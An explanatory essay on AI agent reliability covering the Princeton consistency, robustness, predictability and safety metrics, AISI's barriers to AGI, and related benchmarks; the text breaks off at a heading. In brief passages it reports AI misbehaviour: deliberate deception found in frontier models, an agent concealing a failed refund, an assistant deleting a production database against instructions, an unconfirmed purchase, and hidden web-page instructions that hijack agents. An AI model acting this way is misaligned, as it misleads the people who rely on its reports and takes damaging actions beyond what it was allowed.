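# Reliability of AI agents as a barrier to deployment: what it consists of and how it is measured

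## What does it mean for an AI agent to be reliable?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task over several steps. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, but one with access to an airline's booking database, refund function and rules can handle a passenger's refund request by looking up the booking, checking the rules, issuing the refund and writing back. An agent's reliability covers how dependably it behaves across repeated runs and changed conditions, and what happens when it fails. Engineers have studied reliability in aircraft, reactors, telephone exchanges and ordinary software for decades, but the study of reliability in AI agents is young, and researchers do not yet agree on how much of the older theory applies.

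### How developers test an agent

A scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It passes the request to the model, carries out the tool calls the model produces, feeds the results back and repeats this loop until the task ends. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats every test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together. The same model may behave quite differently in a different scaffold.

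A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. When the run ends, a grader, which may be code, a second language model or a person, decides whether it succeeded. A careful grader checks the resulting state of the world and ignores the agent's closing message. If the agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with graders. τ-bench, for instance, simulates airline and retail customers who want to change bookings or get refunds, while GAIA contains general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

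Accuracy, or the success rate, is the share of runs that succeed. It is the number developers usually publish, often based on a single run of each task.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose an airline tests two agents several times on the same 100 requests, and both complete 80 each time. The steady agent fails the same 20 requests in every run, while the erratic agent fails a different 20 each time. Both would score 80% on a single run.

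With the steady agent, the airline's staff can look for what the 20 failures have in common. Perhaps they are all bookings that involve a second carrier. The airline can then send those bookings to a human and let the agent handle the rest unattended. When its engineers think they have fixed the fault, they can rerun those 20 cases to check.

None of this works with the erratic agent. A request that failed in the morning may succeed when an engineer tries to reproduce the problem. Staff can't route a failing category of request elsewhere, because each of the 100 requests has a one-in-five chance of failure. They must either check them all or accept that 20 passengers will get a wrong result. Two passengers with identical cases may get opposite answers. The Princeton University paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast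 between two models of equal accuracy. It argues that an operator can debug failures and put guardrails around them when they occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but can do neither when they vary from run to run.

The word "identifiable" matters here, because if the 20 failures have nothing visible in common, the airline has learned about 20 old requests and very little about next week's. The erratic agent also has one advantage, which is that trying again helps. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, separates "solid" faults, which an engineer can trigger at will, from "elusive" ones, which depend on rare combinations of circumstances. Repeating a computation on an identical system can get past an elusive fault but not a solid one in the design. If the erratic agent's failures fall at random,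 two attempts in a row will both fail on only 4% of requests, whereas the steady agent will still fail on 20% however often it tries. But a second attempt is useful only if something can tell a failed run from a good one, and only if the first attempt did no damage, such as paying a refund into the wrong account.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the Princeton study, that accuracy is about how often an agent fails, while reliability is about what those failures are like. Besides repeatability, an operator wants to know things such as how much harm a failure does and whether the agent gives any warning of it. At 100% accuracy the distinction would disappear because there would be no failures to describe.

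### The engineering definition and what it presupposes

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Chapter 1* of a handbook of software reliability engineering, Lyu gives the software version of this definition and identifies its components as failure, time and operational environment.

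An example shows how much such a statement can deliver. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, wanted a tester to be able to say, at a known level of confidence, that a program has at least a 0.995 probability of running for 1,000 CPU hours (hours of processor time) without failure. If failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of surviving for a time $t$ is

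$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the claim amounts to no more than about one failure in 200,000 CPU hours. To support a figure of this kind, testers draw test cases in the proportions in which users will send them, record the processor time between failures, and carry on until the estimated failure rate falls below the target. In one of Musa and Ackerman's worked cases the testers saw 98 failures in about 11 CPU hours, with repairs along the way. They could then say with 95% certainty that the system was failing at most 1.467 times per CPU hour. The target was 0.05, so they were not finished.

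That calculation requires a definition of failure, a profile of demands (which requests arrive, and how often) and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that all three are unsettled for AI agents.

Musa and Ackerman count a run as a failure when its outputs do not conform to the requirements, but an agent can produce the right output in an unacceptable way. In one of the Princeton group's examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so it is unclear whether the run failed. An agent can also fail a benchmark task with a solution that is arguably acceptable. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight-booking task in the successor to τ-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark scored this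 as a failure. Anthropic thought the solution was better for the customer than the expected one, though the airline might well consider it a failure too. Some benchmark tasks are also simply wrong. Other researchers found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, and the Princeton group kept only the other 26.

This difficulty predates agents. Avižienis and colleagues called failures "subjective and disputable", because a system can fully meet its specification and still do something its users find unacceptable. The question comes up more often with agents because an ordinary program has a written specification, while much of what people expect of an agent isn't written down anywhere.

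The profile of demands is harder still. A cash machine offers a short menu, and a bank can count how often customers choose each item. An agent may meet arbitrary web pages, unfamiliar tools and anything a user types, so there is no fixed distribution of requests over which to average a failure rate. Suppose that, for the two airline agents, bookings with a second carrier, which the steady agent always fails, grow from a fifth of requests to half. The steady agent's success rate drops from 80% to 50%, though the agent hasn't changed, while the erratic agent's rate stays at 80%. A success rate therefore describes an agent on a particular mix of requests, and is of little use to the operator once that mix changes.

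As for operating conditions, Musa and Ackerman's model with a constant failure rate fits software that never changes, such as a program permanently installed in a computer terminal. An agent is nearly the opposite, because its behaviour varies from run to run and the databases, tools and users around it change over time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability holds only for the exact configuration tested, so the affected parts need new tests after a change to the prompt, the model or a tool. The "stated period" also needs a new unit, and they suggest that exposure could be measured in task-hours or tool calls.

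Pan and his co-authors, who are reliability engineers, are more hopeful about the classical approach than Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. They hold that a claim of reliability makes sense once it comes with a definition of failure, documented evidence and an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions to which the claim applies). Rabanser and colleagues think that applying the classical formula now would mean assuming a fixed set of tasks, a fixed environment and a single notion of failure, none of which agents have. They offer their own measures as a working substitute until the theory can be applied to agents.

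The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different things. An airline that runs one refund agent with five tools can define what counts as a failure, log its requests and freeze its configuration, at least for a while. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose agent considered apart from any deployment. It may well be possible, therefore, to estimate the probability of failure-free operation for a particular deployment long before anyone can do so for a model in general.

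Even in a narrow deployment, an agent's measured reliability depends on how failure is defined. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an agent notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. If the case were a refund request, a grader that checks only whether the refund was completed would mark that run as failed.

### Reliability within dependability

In older computing terminology, reliability is one of five attributes of dependability. Avižienis and colleagues give the original definition of dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Because every real system fails sometimes, they add a second definition, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The airline's agent can illustrate the five attributes.

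| Attribute | Definition in Avižienis and colleagues | A lapse by the airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | readiness for correct service | It is offline on a Sunday evening |
| Reliability | continuity of correct service | It works for most of the day, then misreads a fare rule |
| Safety | absence of catastrophic consequences | It cancels a whole flight's bookings |
| Integrity | absence of improper system alterations | It edits a record that it had no reason to touch |
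| Maintainability | ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Nobody can update its rules without breaking it |

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" for more than the second row of the table. They also include the severity of failures and whether an agent can tell that it is likely to fail. They leave out availability and maintainability, arguing that these depend more on the servers and software that deliver the agent than on how the agent behaves. Integrity is not a separate category in their scheme, although one of the safety rules they check on τ-bench forbids unauthorised modifications. They acknowledge the large overlap with dependability but keep the word "reliability" because the safety standards they draw on use it.

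The newer behavioural measures of reliability do not cover alignment, the question of whether an AI system pursues the goals that people want it to pursue. They assess the pattern of an agent's behaviour, not its purpose. An agent can behave the same way every time, cope with odd phrasing and state its confidence accurately while working towards something its user never intended. If the airline's agent turned down every valid refund claim to save money, it would still get a perfect score for repeatability. Under the classical definition, which refers to a system's *intended* function, the agent would fail each time it received a valid claim.

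Resistance to attack is also separate from reliability. Avižienis and colleagues classify an attack as a malicious fault from outside the system, and define security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Princeton measures cover natural variation and accidental faults, such as a database that times out or a date in an unusual format. Security testing covers attacks, such as a web page with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent.

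There is a statistical reason to separate accidental failures from attacks. Testing can estimate how often accidents happen, but an attacker looks for inputs that make the agent fail. An attacker who knew which 20 requests defeat the steady agent could send only those, and the success rate would be zero. In practice the distinction is less clear. One rule the Princeton group checks is that the agent resists customers who try to talk their way around policy, and Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in the operating envelope.

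### Automation and augmentation

How much reliability an agent needs depends on how its output is used. In automation, the output takes effect directly, as when an agent issues a refund. In augmentation, a person reviews the output first, as when a programmer reads a suggested change before accepting it. Rabanser and colleagues credit this human review with the wide adoption of AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They also remark in the companion piece that variation is desirable in some augmentation tasks, since a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be poor at its job.

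The erratic agent would take more of the airline's staff time. The airline can use it if staff approve every refund, but they would have to review 100 refunds to get 80 good results. The steady agent needs a person only for the bookings it is known to get wrong, so the airline can automate the rest.

However, review helps only to the extent that the reviewer catches errors. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair is done wrong, although no single component appears to have failed. The assistant is nominally augmenting the technician's work, but if the technician approves whatever appears on the screen, the work is effectively automated, even though nobody decided to automate it.

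## Where does the UK AI Security Institute place reliability among the barriers to AGI?

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, named reliability as one of a handful of things that current AI lacks. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) examines what still separates today's systems from AI that could automate most cognitive labour. AISI's blog post of 23 October, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, summarises the findings.

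AISI uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as shorthand for AI that could automate most cognitive labour. It expects that such a system might exist for a considerable time before it takes over much actual work, because adoption tends to lag behind invention, and it takes no position on whether automation on that scale would be desirable. The definition concerns only what a system can do, so AISI's list of barriers covers technical obstacles. Reliability fits this list a little awkwardly. If an agent could do every task in an office but sometimes failed, whether it met the definition would depend on how much failure the definition allows, which AISI does not specify.

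### Whom AISI asked

Heitmann and his three co-authors reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside AISI, and held a workshop with the institute's own Research Unit. Experts disagree about whether scaling, which means training and running language models with ever more computing power, will be enough to produce AGI. Some think AGI will need a fundamentally different method. AISI mostly interviewed people who expect scaling to suffice, because it wanted to examine barriers in the relatively near future. It warns that the result does not represent the full range of expert opinion.

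Reliability's presence on the list is more convincing because the interviewees expect the current approach to succeed and so have little reason to exaggerate its faults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which appeared the same month, offers some further support. It scores AI systems against a range of cognitive abilities and also counts hallucination (the invention of false information) and learning after training among the unsolved problems.

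The same choice makes it hard to tell from the list what might be missing. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature, has its own list, which includes learning from about as much experience as a human needs and coping with situations unlike those in the training data, where current systems "degrade unpredictably". Neither has a heading in AISI's blog post, although failing at the second is close to what many people mean by unreliability. Someone who expects scaling to suffice may regard a wrong answer to an unfamiliar request as an occasional error that the next model will make less often, while a sceptic may regard it as a symptom of a problem with the method itself. Heitmann and colleagues allow for the sceptic's view. They attribute much of the progress so far to greater computing power, but say it is uncertain how much of the remaining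 progress will need new research ideas.

### Six headings and eight indicators

The blog post discusses six limitations and suggests, for each, what would count as evidence of progress.

| Limitation | AISI's assessment in 2025 | Evidence of progress AISI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Expert-level results in some areas of mathematics and coding, weaker ones where nobody can easily check the answer | Officially judged wins in contests without automatic grading, such as some essay prizes |
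| Tasks that take people a long time | Humans still ahead on tasks of more than a few hours | Success on longer tasks, in software and beyond it |
| Complex environments | Surprising failures in realistic settings | Better results in field tests |
| Reliability | Occasional errors, often made with confidence | Scores on long-reasoning and hallucination benchmarks |
| Adaptability | Little ability to learn on the job | Better use of long contexts; models that update themselves in real applications |
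| Original insight | Research papers that recycle ideas or pursue dull ones | More AI-generated hypotheses that hold up; AI-written papers in top journals |

Accounts of the report differ on how many limitations it identifies. The abstract sorts them into four groups: weak performance on certain types of task, insufficient reliability, insufficient adaptability and low capacity for original insight. The table splits the first group into three rows, which makes six headings. The abstract also mentions eight "indicators of progress", which are things to track. The blog post's introduction mentions eight limitations, but the post covers only six. Some headings presumably cover more than one indicator, but neither text lists the eight. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton were evidently counting the headings when they wrote of AISI's "six barriers to AGI".

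AISI does not rank the six barriers. It reports that most of its interviewees considered the lack of original insight a major shortcoming, and that some thought AGI impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after release. It does not indicate how many were worried about reliability. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a forum post from July, calls reliability the biggest obstacle and also the one that has improved most clearly, but this is one commentator's opinion.

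Evidence from 2026 on the other five limitations is uneven. The clearest change is in long tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of task AI can complete, reported in January that this length had grown about sixfold in nine months. The seven-month doubling time AISI had cited would have produced only about a 2.4-fold increase. For complex environments, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, still described deployed systems whose performance shifts or collapses unpredictably, though they were summarising earlier work rather than reporting a new field test. On adaptability, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* maintained in May that current systems adapt only with humans in the loop. On tasks that are hard to verify, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review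 of the science of general-purpose AI, offers only the general finding that performance remains "jagged across tasks and contexts". On original insight, Rabanser and colleagues had a hunch that a closer look at each of the other barriers would reveal many measures on which progress had been slow, but a hunch should carry little weight against actual results.

### What AISI says about reliability

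AISI describes the reliability problem as AI systems occasionally making errors, such as hallucinating false information. It says these errors make people less willing to use AI where the stakes are high. Errors also spoil long tasks, because small mistakes in many successive steps can add up to a large failure.

The first consequence is about adoption, and it can apply even when an agent usually succeeds, as the erratic airline agent does. The second is about capability, since an agent that goes off course during a week's work cannot do that work. AISI separates capability from adoption when it defines AGI, but its account of reliability includes both.

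AISI adds that AI systems are often "confidently wrong", which suggests that they have little "meta-awareness" of how much they know. It considers this important because real decisions often involve forecasts and calculated risks. An employee who is unsure of a fare rule can look it up or ask a colleague, but an agent that gives no sign of doubt may apply the wrong rule.

AISI notes, however, that a hallucination may not reflect a limit on capability, and offers two other explanations. One is that training rewards confident claims. Suppose a model in training gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If it has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns a tenth of a point on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Repeated training on such scores favours guessing, even in a model that could have learned to recognise its own uncertainty.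 The other explanation is deliberate deception, which AISI says researchers have detected in several frontier models.

Suppose the airline's agent tells a passenger that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. The agent may have misread the database, its training may have favoured a confident reply, or it may have concealed a failure it had detected. A raw count of hallucinations can't separate these causes, but they have different remedies. A misreading calls for a more capable model or a better tool, a habit of guessing calls for different scoring in training, and deception calls for alignment research. The distinction matters for forecasting AGI because a bad scoring rule may be much easier to fix than a missing ability.

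### The benchmarks AISI proposes

AISI names five benchmarks for tracking reliability. It cites RE-Bench and HCAST, both developed by METR, as examples of long problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. RE-Bench contains open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. HCAST consists largely of software tasks, and METR recorded how long skilled people took to do them.

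If small errors compound, agents should succeed less often as tasks get longer. HCAST can show whether they do, but it is less good at showing why. A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, but it may also contain a step the agent can't do at all, and someone would have to read the record of each failed run to tell which was the cause. RE-Bench has a further drawback as a test of reliability, because its developers compared agents with human experts using the best result from several attempts. That is a sensible way to find out what an agent can achieve, but an agent that produces one excellent result and four useless ones would still do well.

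The other three benchmarks deal with hallucination:

- HalluEval mainly tests whether a model can recognise invented content in a text. A model might be good at this and still invent things when it writes.
- HalluLens examines what the model itself writes, and distinguishes answers that contradict the material supplied from answers that conflict with what the model's training data contained. Some of its questions concern things that don't exist, so the right response is to decline. That brings it closer than the others to AISI's worry about meta-awareness.
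- HHEM is a small model that estimates whether a source text supports a summary of it. It is cheap enough to run on thousands of summaries, but it takes the source for granted. The maintenance assistant in Pan and colleagues' example retrieved an outdated procedure, and a faithful summary of that procedure would pass.

All three judge text, but an agent also acts. If the airline's agent pays a refund into the wrong account and then accurately reports which account it used, it has not hallucinated. None of the five benchmarks scores whether repeated runs agree or whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The second omission is odd, given how much AISI emphasizes confident mistakes.

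### Where the category overlaps with its neighbours

AISI uses "reliability" in more than one sense. Under its own heading, it mostly means freedom from occasional errors. In the discussion of long tasks, AISI writes that automation requires systems that "act reliably over long time-horizons", which is closer to staying on course. AISI also extrapolates METR's trend there to models that complete month-long tasks by 2030 "with 50% reliability". In that phrase the word means the success rate, and few employers would call an agent reliable at that rate.

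AISI also mentions several parts of reliability under other headings. Self-correction appears under long tasks and unexpected obstacles under complex environments, while a model's awareness of what it knows appears under reliability. None of the six headings covers consistency, in the sense of getting the same result from the same task twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses hallucination under reliability, but it includes inconsistent performance as well, with the example that models can do markedly worse on a maths problem when irrelevant information is added. That is a failure of robustness, which none of the five benchmarks on AISI's list is designed to measure.

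Because of these overlaps, one improvement can look like progress against several barriers. If agents made fewer mistakes at each step, they would complete longer tasks even if they were no better at planning, so both the reliability and the long-task indicators would rise. The overlaps also make failures hard to interpret. In Project Vend, one of AISI's examples of a complex environment, Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine, which did not turn a profit. The same loss could come from poor commercial judgement every day, which would be a lack of ability, or from a few expensive mistakes in an otherwise well-run business, which would be a lack of reliability.

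To separate limits in capability from unreliability, it helps to consider the high jumper imagined by Prunty and colleagues, who clears any bar up to two metres and reliably fails above it. Knowing that height predicts the next jump far better than knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of all bars so far. Prunty and colleagues similarly try to infer what an AI system can do from its results on test questions that a language model has labelled by type and level of mental demand. A jumper who fails at three metres has reached a limit, whereas one who sometimes knocks down a bar at a metre and a half is unreliable. AISI's headings would group both kinds of failure together whenever the task was long or the setting messy.

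Prunty and colleagues also use the analogy to argue that predictability, "not task reliability *per se*", should be the main concern, because an organisation can work around failures that it sees coming. Their disagreement with AISI is partly about vocabulary, since Rabanser and colleagues count predictability as one part of reliability. But it also has a practical bearing on the choice of benchmarks, because a system could improve on AISI's indicators by hallucinating less each year while its remaining errors became no easier to anticipate.

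AISI also does not specify how reliable AI must be before reliability stops being a barrier. It says only that AI needs further advances "on all fronts" before it can reliably automate most cognitive labour. A single threshold for all such labour would probably be meaningless, since a prescription dose needs a stricter standard than a date in a draft memo. Separate thresholds for different kinds of work would be more useful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes autonomous work, a level at which they think unpredictable failures would be rare enough to tolerate. This range is their judgement, not a measured requirement, but a hospital or an airline could at least test an agent against it.

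## Into which parts can reliability be divided?

AISI named reliability as a barrier but did not divide it into parts. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For the airline's agent, consistency means deciding the same refund request the same way each time. Robustness means coping when a passenger words the request oddly or the booking database times out. Predictability means that the agent can identify when it is likely to fail, and safety means that its failures do limited damage. They intend all four to be independent of accuracy, so a less capable agent could score higher on them than a more capable one.

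### What the scheme takes from engineering

The Princeton group surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, process control, road vehicles, rail signalling and medical devices, and looked for concerns that these fields share under different names.

Consistency is the simplest part of reliability. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires deterministic behaviour, and nuclear safety systems must respond the same way every time, within tight timing margins. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how much an agent's results, steps and resource use vary from run to run.

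To assess robustness, aircraft makers test equipment against extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. Engineers in chemical plants trace the consequences of possible deviations in a process. ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers failures that occur even though every component works as designed, such as when a sensor reaches its limits. These failures are probably the closest parallel to an agent misreading an unusual sentence.

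The idea of predictability comes from fields where engineers model failures in advance, such as nuclear engineering, where they list the ways a plant can fail and estimate how likely each is. Many safety systems also switch to a reduced "safe mode" when uncertainty passes a threshold. Safety, the last of the four parts, reflects the practice of setting stricter targets for worse outcomes. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

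The parallel is weakest for predictability. Engineers predict the failures of a nuclear plant, whereas the Princeton metrics rely on the agent's assessment of itself. Suppose the steady airline agent always fails on bookings with a second carrier but states the same confidence for every request. The airline's staff could foresee every failure, but the agent would do badly on any test of whether its confidence separates successes from failures. The scheme's consistency metrics would capture the agent's steadiness, but it has no metric for how well people can predict an agent's failures.

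Rabanser and colleagues describe their four-part scheme as a synthesis of existing practice, not derived from first principles, and they don't claim it is the only possible one. After reviewers commented, they considered a new title that would stress measurement over definition, but they kept the old one because other researchers were already citing it.

### Twelve metrics

Each part has between two and four metrics. All run from 0 to 1, and a higher score is better.

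| Part | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by distribution | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by sequence | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resource | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
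| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy it keeps when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy it keeps when users word the task differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, for example, 80% confidence goes with an 80% success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
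| Predictability | Brier score | How close each stated confidence comes to the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when the agent does break a rule |

Princeton University's *Methodology*, which documents the group's online results, lists two other measures that do not count towards the totals. One tracks whether an agent's stated confidence stays steady when it repeats a task. The other estimates how much an operator could reduce errors by accepting only the agent's more confident answers.

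Several of the metrics are designed to factor out accuracy. The robustness metrics, for example, divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy. An agent that falls from 40% to 36% scores 0.9, the same as one that falls from 90% to 81%. Similarly, an agent that fails every task on every attempt gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. The metrics are therefore of little use unless they are reported with accuracy.

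The separation is incomplete, however. Suppose an agent states its average success rate as its confidence on every task. Its Brier score would be 0.75 if it succeeded half the time and 0.91 if it succeeded 90% of the time, even though it could not tell which tasks it would fail in either case. Part of any rise in predictability may therefore come from higher accuracy alone.

To check that the metrics correspond to real problems, Rabanser and colleagues matched them to three public failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions, which they link to harm severity and prompt robustness. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, which they link to compliance and trajectory consistency. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, which they link to calibration and outcome consistency. They conclude that systematic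 testing could have identified each weakness before release. This is plausible, but they matched descriptions of the failures to metrics afterwards, and a test would have helped only if it included a situation similar enough to trigger the failure.

### The overall score

The group also combines the metrics into one number, the equal average of consistency, predictability and robustness:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{Con}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{Pred}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{Rob}}\right)$$

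The robustness score is the average of its three metrics. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources, so the two trajectory metrics together make up a third of the score. The predictability score is the Brier score alone, because it already reflects both calibration and discrimination.

As a result, the Brier score makes up a third of the total and outcome consistency only a ninth. The Princeton formula scores outcome consistency from 0, for an agent with an even chance of success on every task, to 1, for an agent whose runs always agree. The steady and erratic airline agents both succeed on 80% of requests, but the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent, over many runs, 0.36. If they were equal in everything else, their overall scores would differ by only 0.07, even though the airline could automate most of the steady agent's work and would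 have to check everything the erratic agent did.

Rabanser and colleagues advise operators to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application and to change the weights where necessary. For example, an operator who wants varied ideas from an agent might leave out trajectory consistency, while an operator who must audit every step would keep it.

Safety stays out of the overall score. The group's reason is that averages hide rare, severe failures. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have an excellent average. The group reports safety separately and treats any decline in it as a hard constraint, which a gain in robustness, say, cannot offset. The separate score multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity:

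$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

But this is also an average, so it has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, always with the maximum severity of 1, scores 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, always with the lowest severity of 0.25. The harm severity metric distinguishes them (0 for the first agent, 0.75 for the second), so an operator should read the two safety metrics and not just the score that combines them.

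### How the Princeton group tested agents

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, ranging from small, cheap models such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An earlier version covered 14 models. It involved over 500 benchmark runs (presumably passes through a whole benchmark), according to Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a government request for information.

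The agents attempted two sets of tasks:

- **GAIA:** 165 questions at three levels of difficulty. The easiest take one or two steps and the hardest six or more. The grader compares a short answer with the correct one, and people typically get more than 90% right.
- **τ-bench:** the 26 airline tasks without known errors. The grader compares the final state of the database with the expected state. With so few tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

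The group used one scaffold for each benchmark and warns that other scaffolds might give quite different results.

Every agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions, for a total of 14,325 runs across the 15 models. Language models normally choose words with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. The group set temperature to zero where it could, so that the model would always pick the most likely next word. Outputs still vary somewhat at that setting, partly because rounding errors on the provider's servers depend on how many other requests the servers are handling.

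Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cannot be set to a temperature of zero, so the group left them at the provider's default. Differences in consistency between these and other models may therefore partly reflect the different settings. The group also notes that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in a deployment that uses a higher temperature for better accuracy.

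The test of changed wording used five paraphrases of each task, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The test of changed formats used the group's software to rename data fields and rewrite dates and times, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM".

The software also injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2, mostly timeouts or server errors. In the paper's pseudocode, however, the software itself retries each disrupted call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiment ran as printed, all three retries would fail for about one in ten disrupted calls, and only about 2% of all calls would return a fault to the agent. A high score for fault robustness might then mainly reflect how rarely the agents encountered faults.

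After an agent finished a task, the group asked it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. This rating could help an operator decide whether to check the result, but it would come too late to stop a wrong refund. The group considered more elaborate methods, but most need extra models, extra training data or internal probabilities that companies do not provide to ordinary users.

GPT-4o assessed safety by checking the record of each run for violations, such as an incorrect refund or a skipped identity check, and rating their severity. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may be an unreliable judge. GPT-4o is also older than most of the models it assessed.

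The main result, that accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, depends on all these choices.

### Three other ways to divide reliability

Other researchers divide reliability differently. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents under several kinds of stress at once. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) concentrates on task length. Pan and colleagues, the reliability engineers, adopt the four Princeton parts and add two.

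| Scheme | Parts | Tests of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Consistency, robustness, predictability, safety | 15 models, 191 tasks |
| Gupta | Repetition, changes to the task description, tool faults | 2 models, 20 tasks |
| Khanal and colleagues | Decline with length, spread of results, partial completion, loss of coherence | 10 models, 396 tasks |
| Pan and colleagues | The four Princeton parts, recoverability, governability | None |

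The Princeton study changes one condition at a time. Gupta instead defines a "reliability surface", $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$, which gives the average chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed when changes to the wording have strength $\varepsilon$ and tool faults have intensity $\lambda$. Separate tests of wording and faults would miss a case where an airline agent copes with either a passenger who corrects herself halfway through a request or a slow booking system, but fails when both happen together.

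Gupta's surface also includes accuracy in the measurement. With one run and no disturbance, it equals the success rate, so an agent that always fails scores 0. This suits an operator who wants to know what share of bookings will go through, but it doesn't distinguish an incapable agent from an erratic one. It also doesn't measure confidence or severity. The experiment was small, with two runs per task, two levels of faults and three of changed wording. Each combination of model, scaffold and conditions had 40 runs, so a single failure changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

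Khanal and colleagues sort tasks by how long a person would need for them, from under five minutes to over two hours. The Princeton group stopped each τ-bench run after five minutes and each GAIA run after ten, so its data don't cover how an agent behaves over hours of work. Khanal and colleagues criticise the Princeton paper for lacking "empirical validation at scale", which is hard to accept because even its earlier version covered 14 models. Their own study is larger, with 23,392 runs, but task length is the more important difference.

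Khanal and colleagues' first metric, the reliability decay curve, shows how the chance that all repeated runs succeed changes as tasks get longer. Their second, the variance amplification factor, compares the spread of success rates among long tasks with the spread among short ones. Despite its name, it does not measure whether repeated runs of the same task agree. An agent that always completed the same half of the long tasks and always failed the rest would be perfectly consistent, but its success rates would be widely spread. Khanal and colleagues conclude that a high value is a sign of capability, not instability.

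The graceful degradation score gives partial credit, which neither the Princeton scheme nor Gupta's does. In one software task, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause of a slow database query, 0.35 for a fix that works, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. This separates an agent that nearly finished from one that barely started. But an agent that fixed the query, corrupted the data and failed the tests would score 0.60. An agent that found the cause and then stopped to ask for help would score at most 0.45, though the database's owner might well prefer it.

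The last of the four metrics, the meltdown onset point, is meant to identify the step at which an agent loses coherence. It flags a sudden rise in the entropy, or disorder, of the agent's most recent tool calls. The test would miss an agent stuck repeating a single tool call, which shows no disorder, even though Khanal and colleagues count looping as a form of meltdown. The Princeton scheme has no similar metric, although one of its own examples would require one. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became hostile or declared its love for users in long conversations, until Microsoft limited conversation length. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency metrics would capture such behaviour, but their metrics compare separate runs rather than the beginning and end of a single run.

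### What happens after an error

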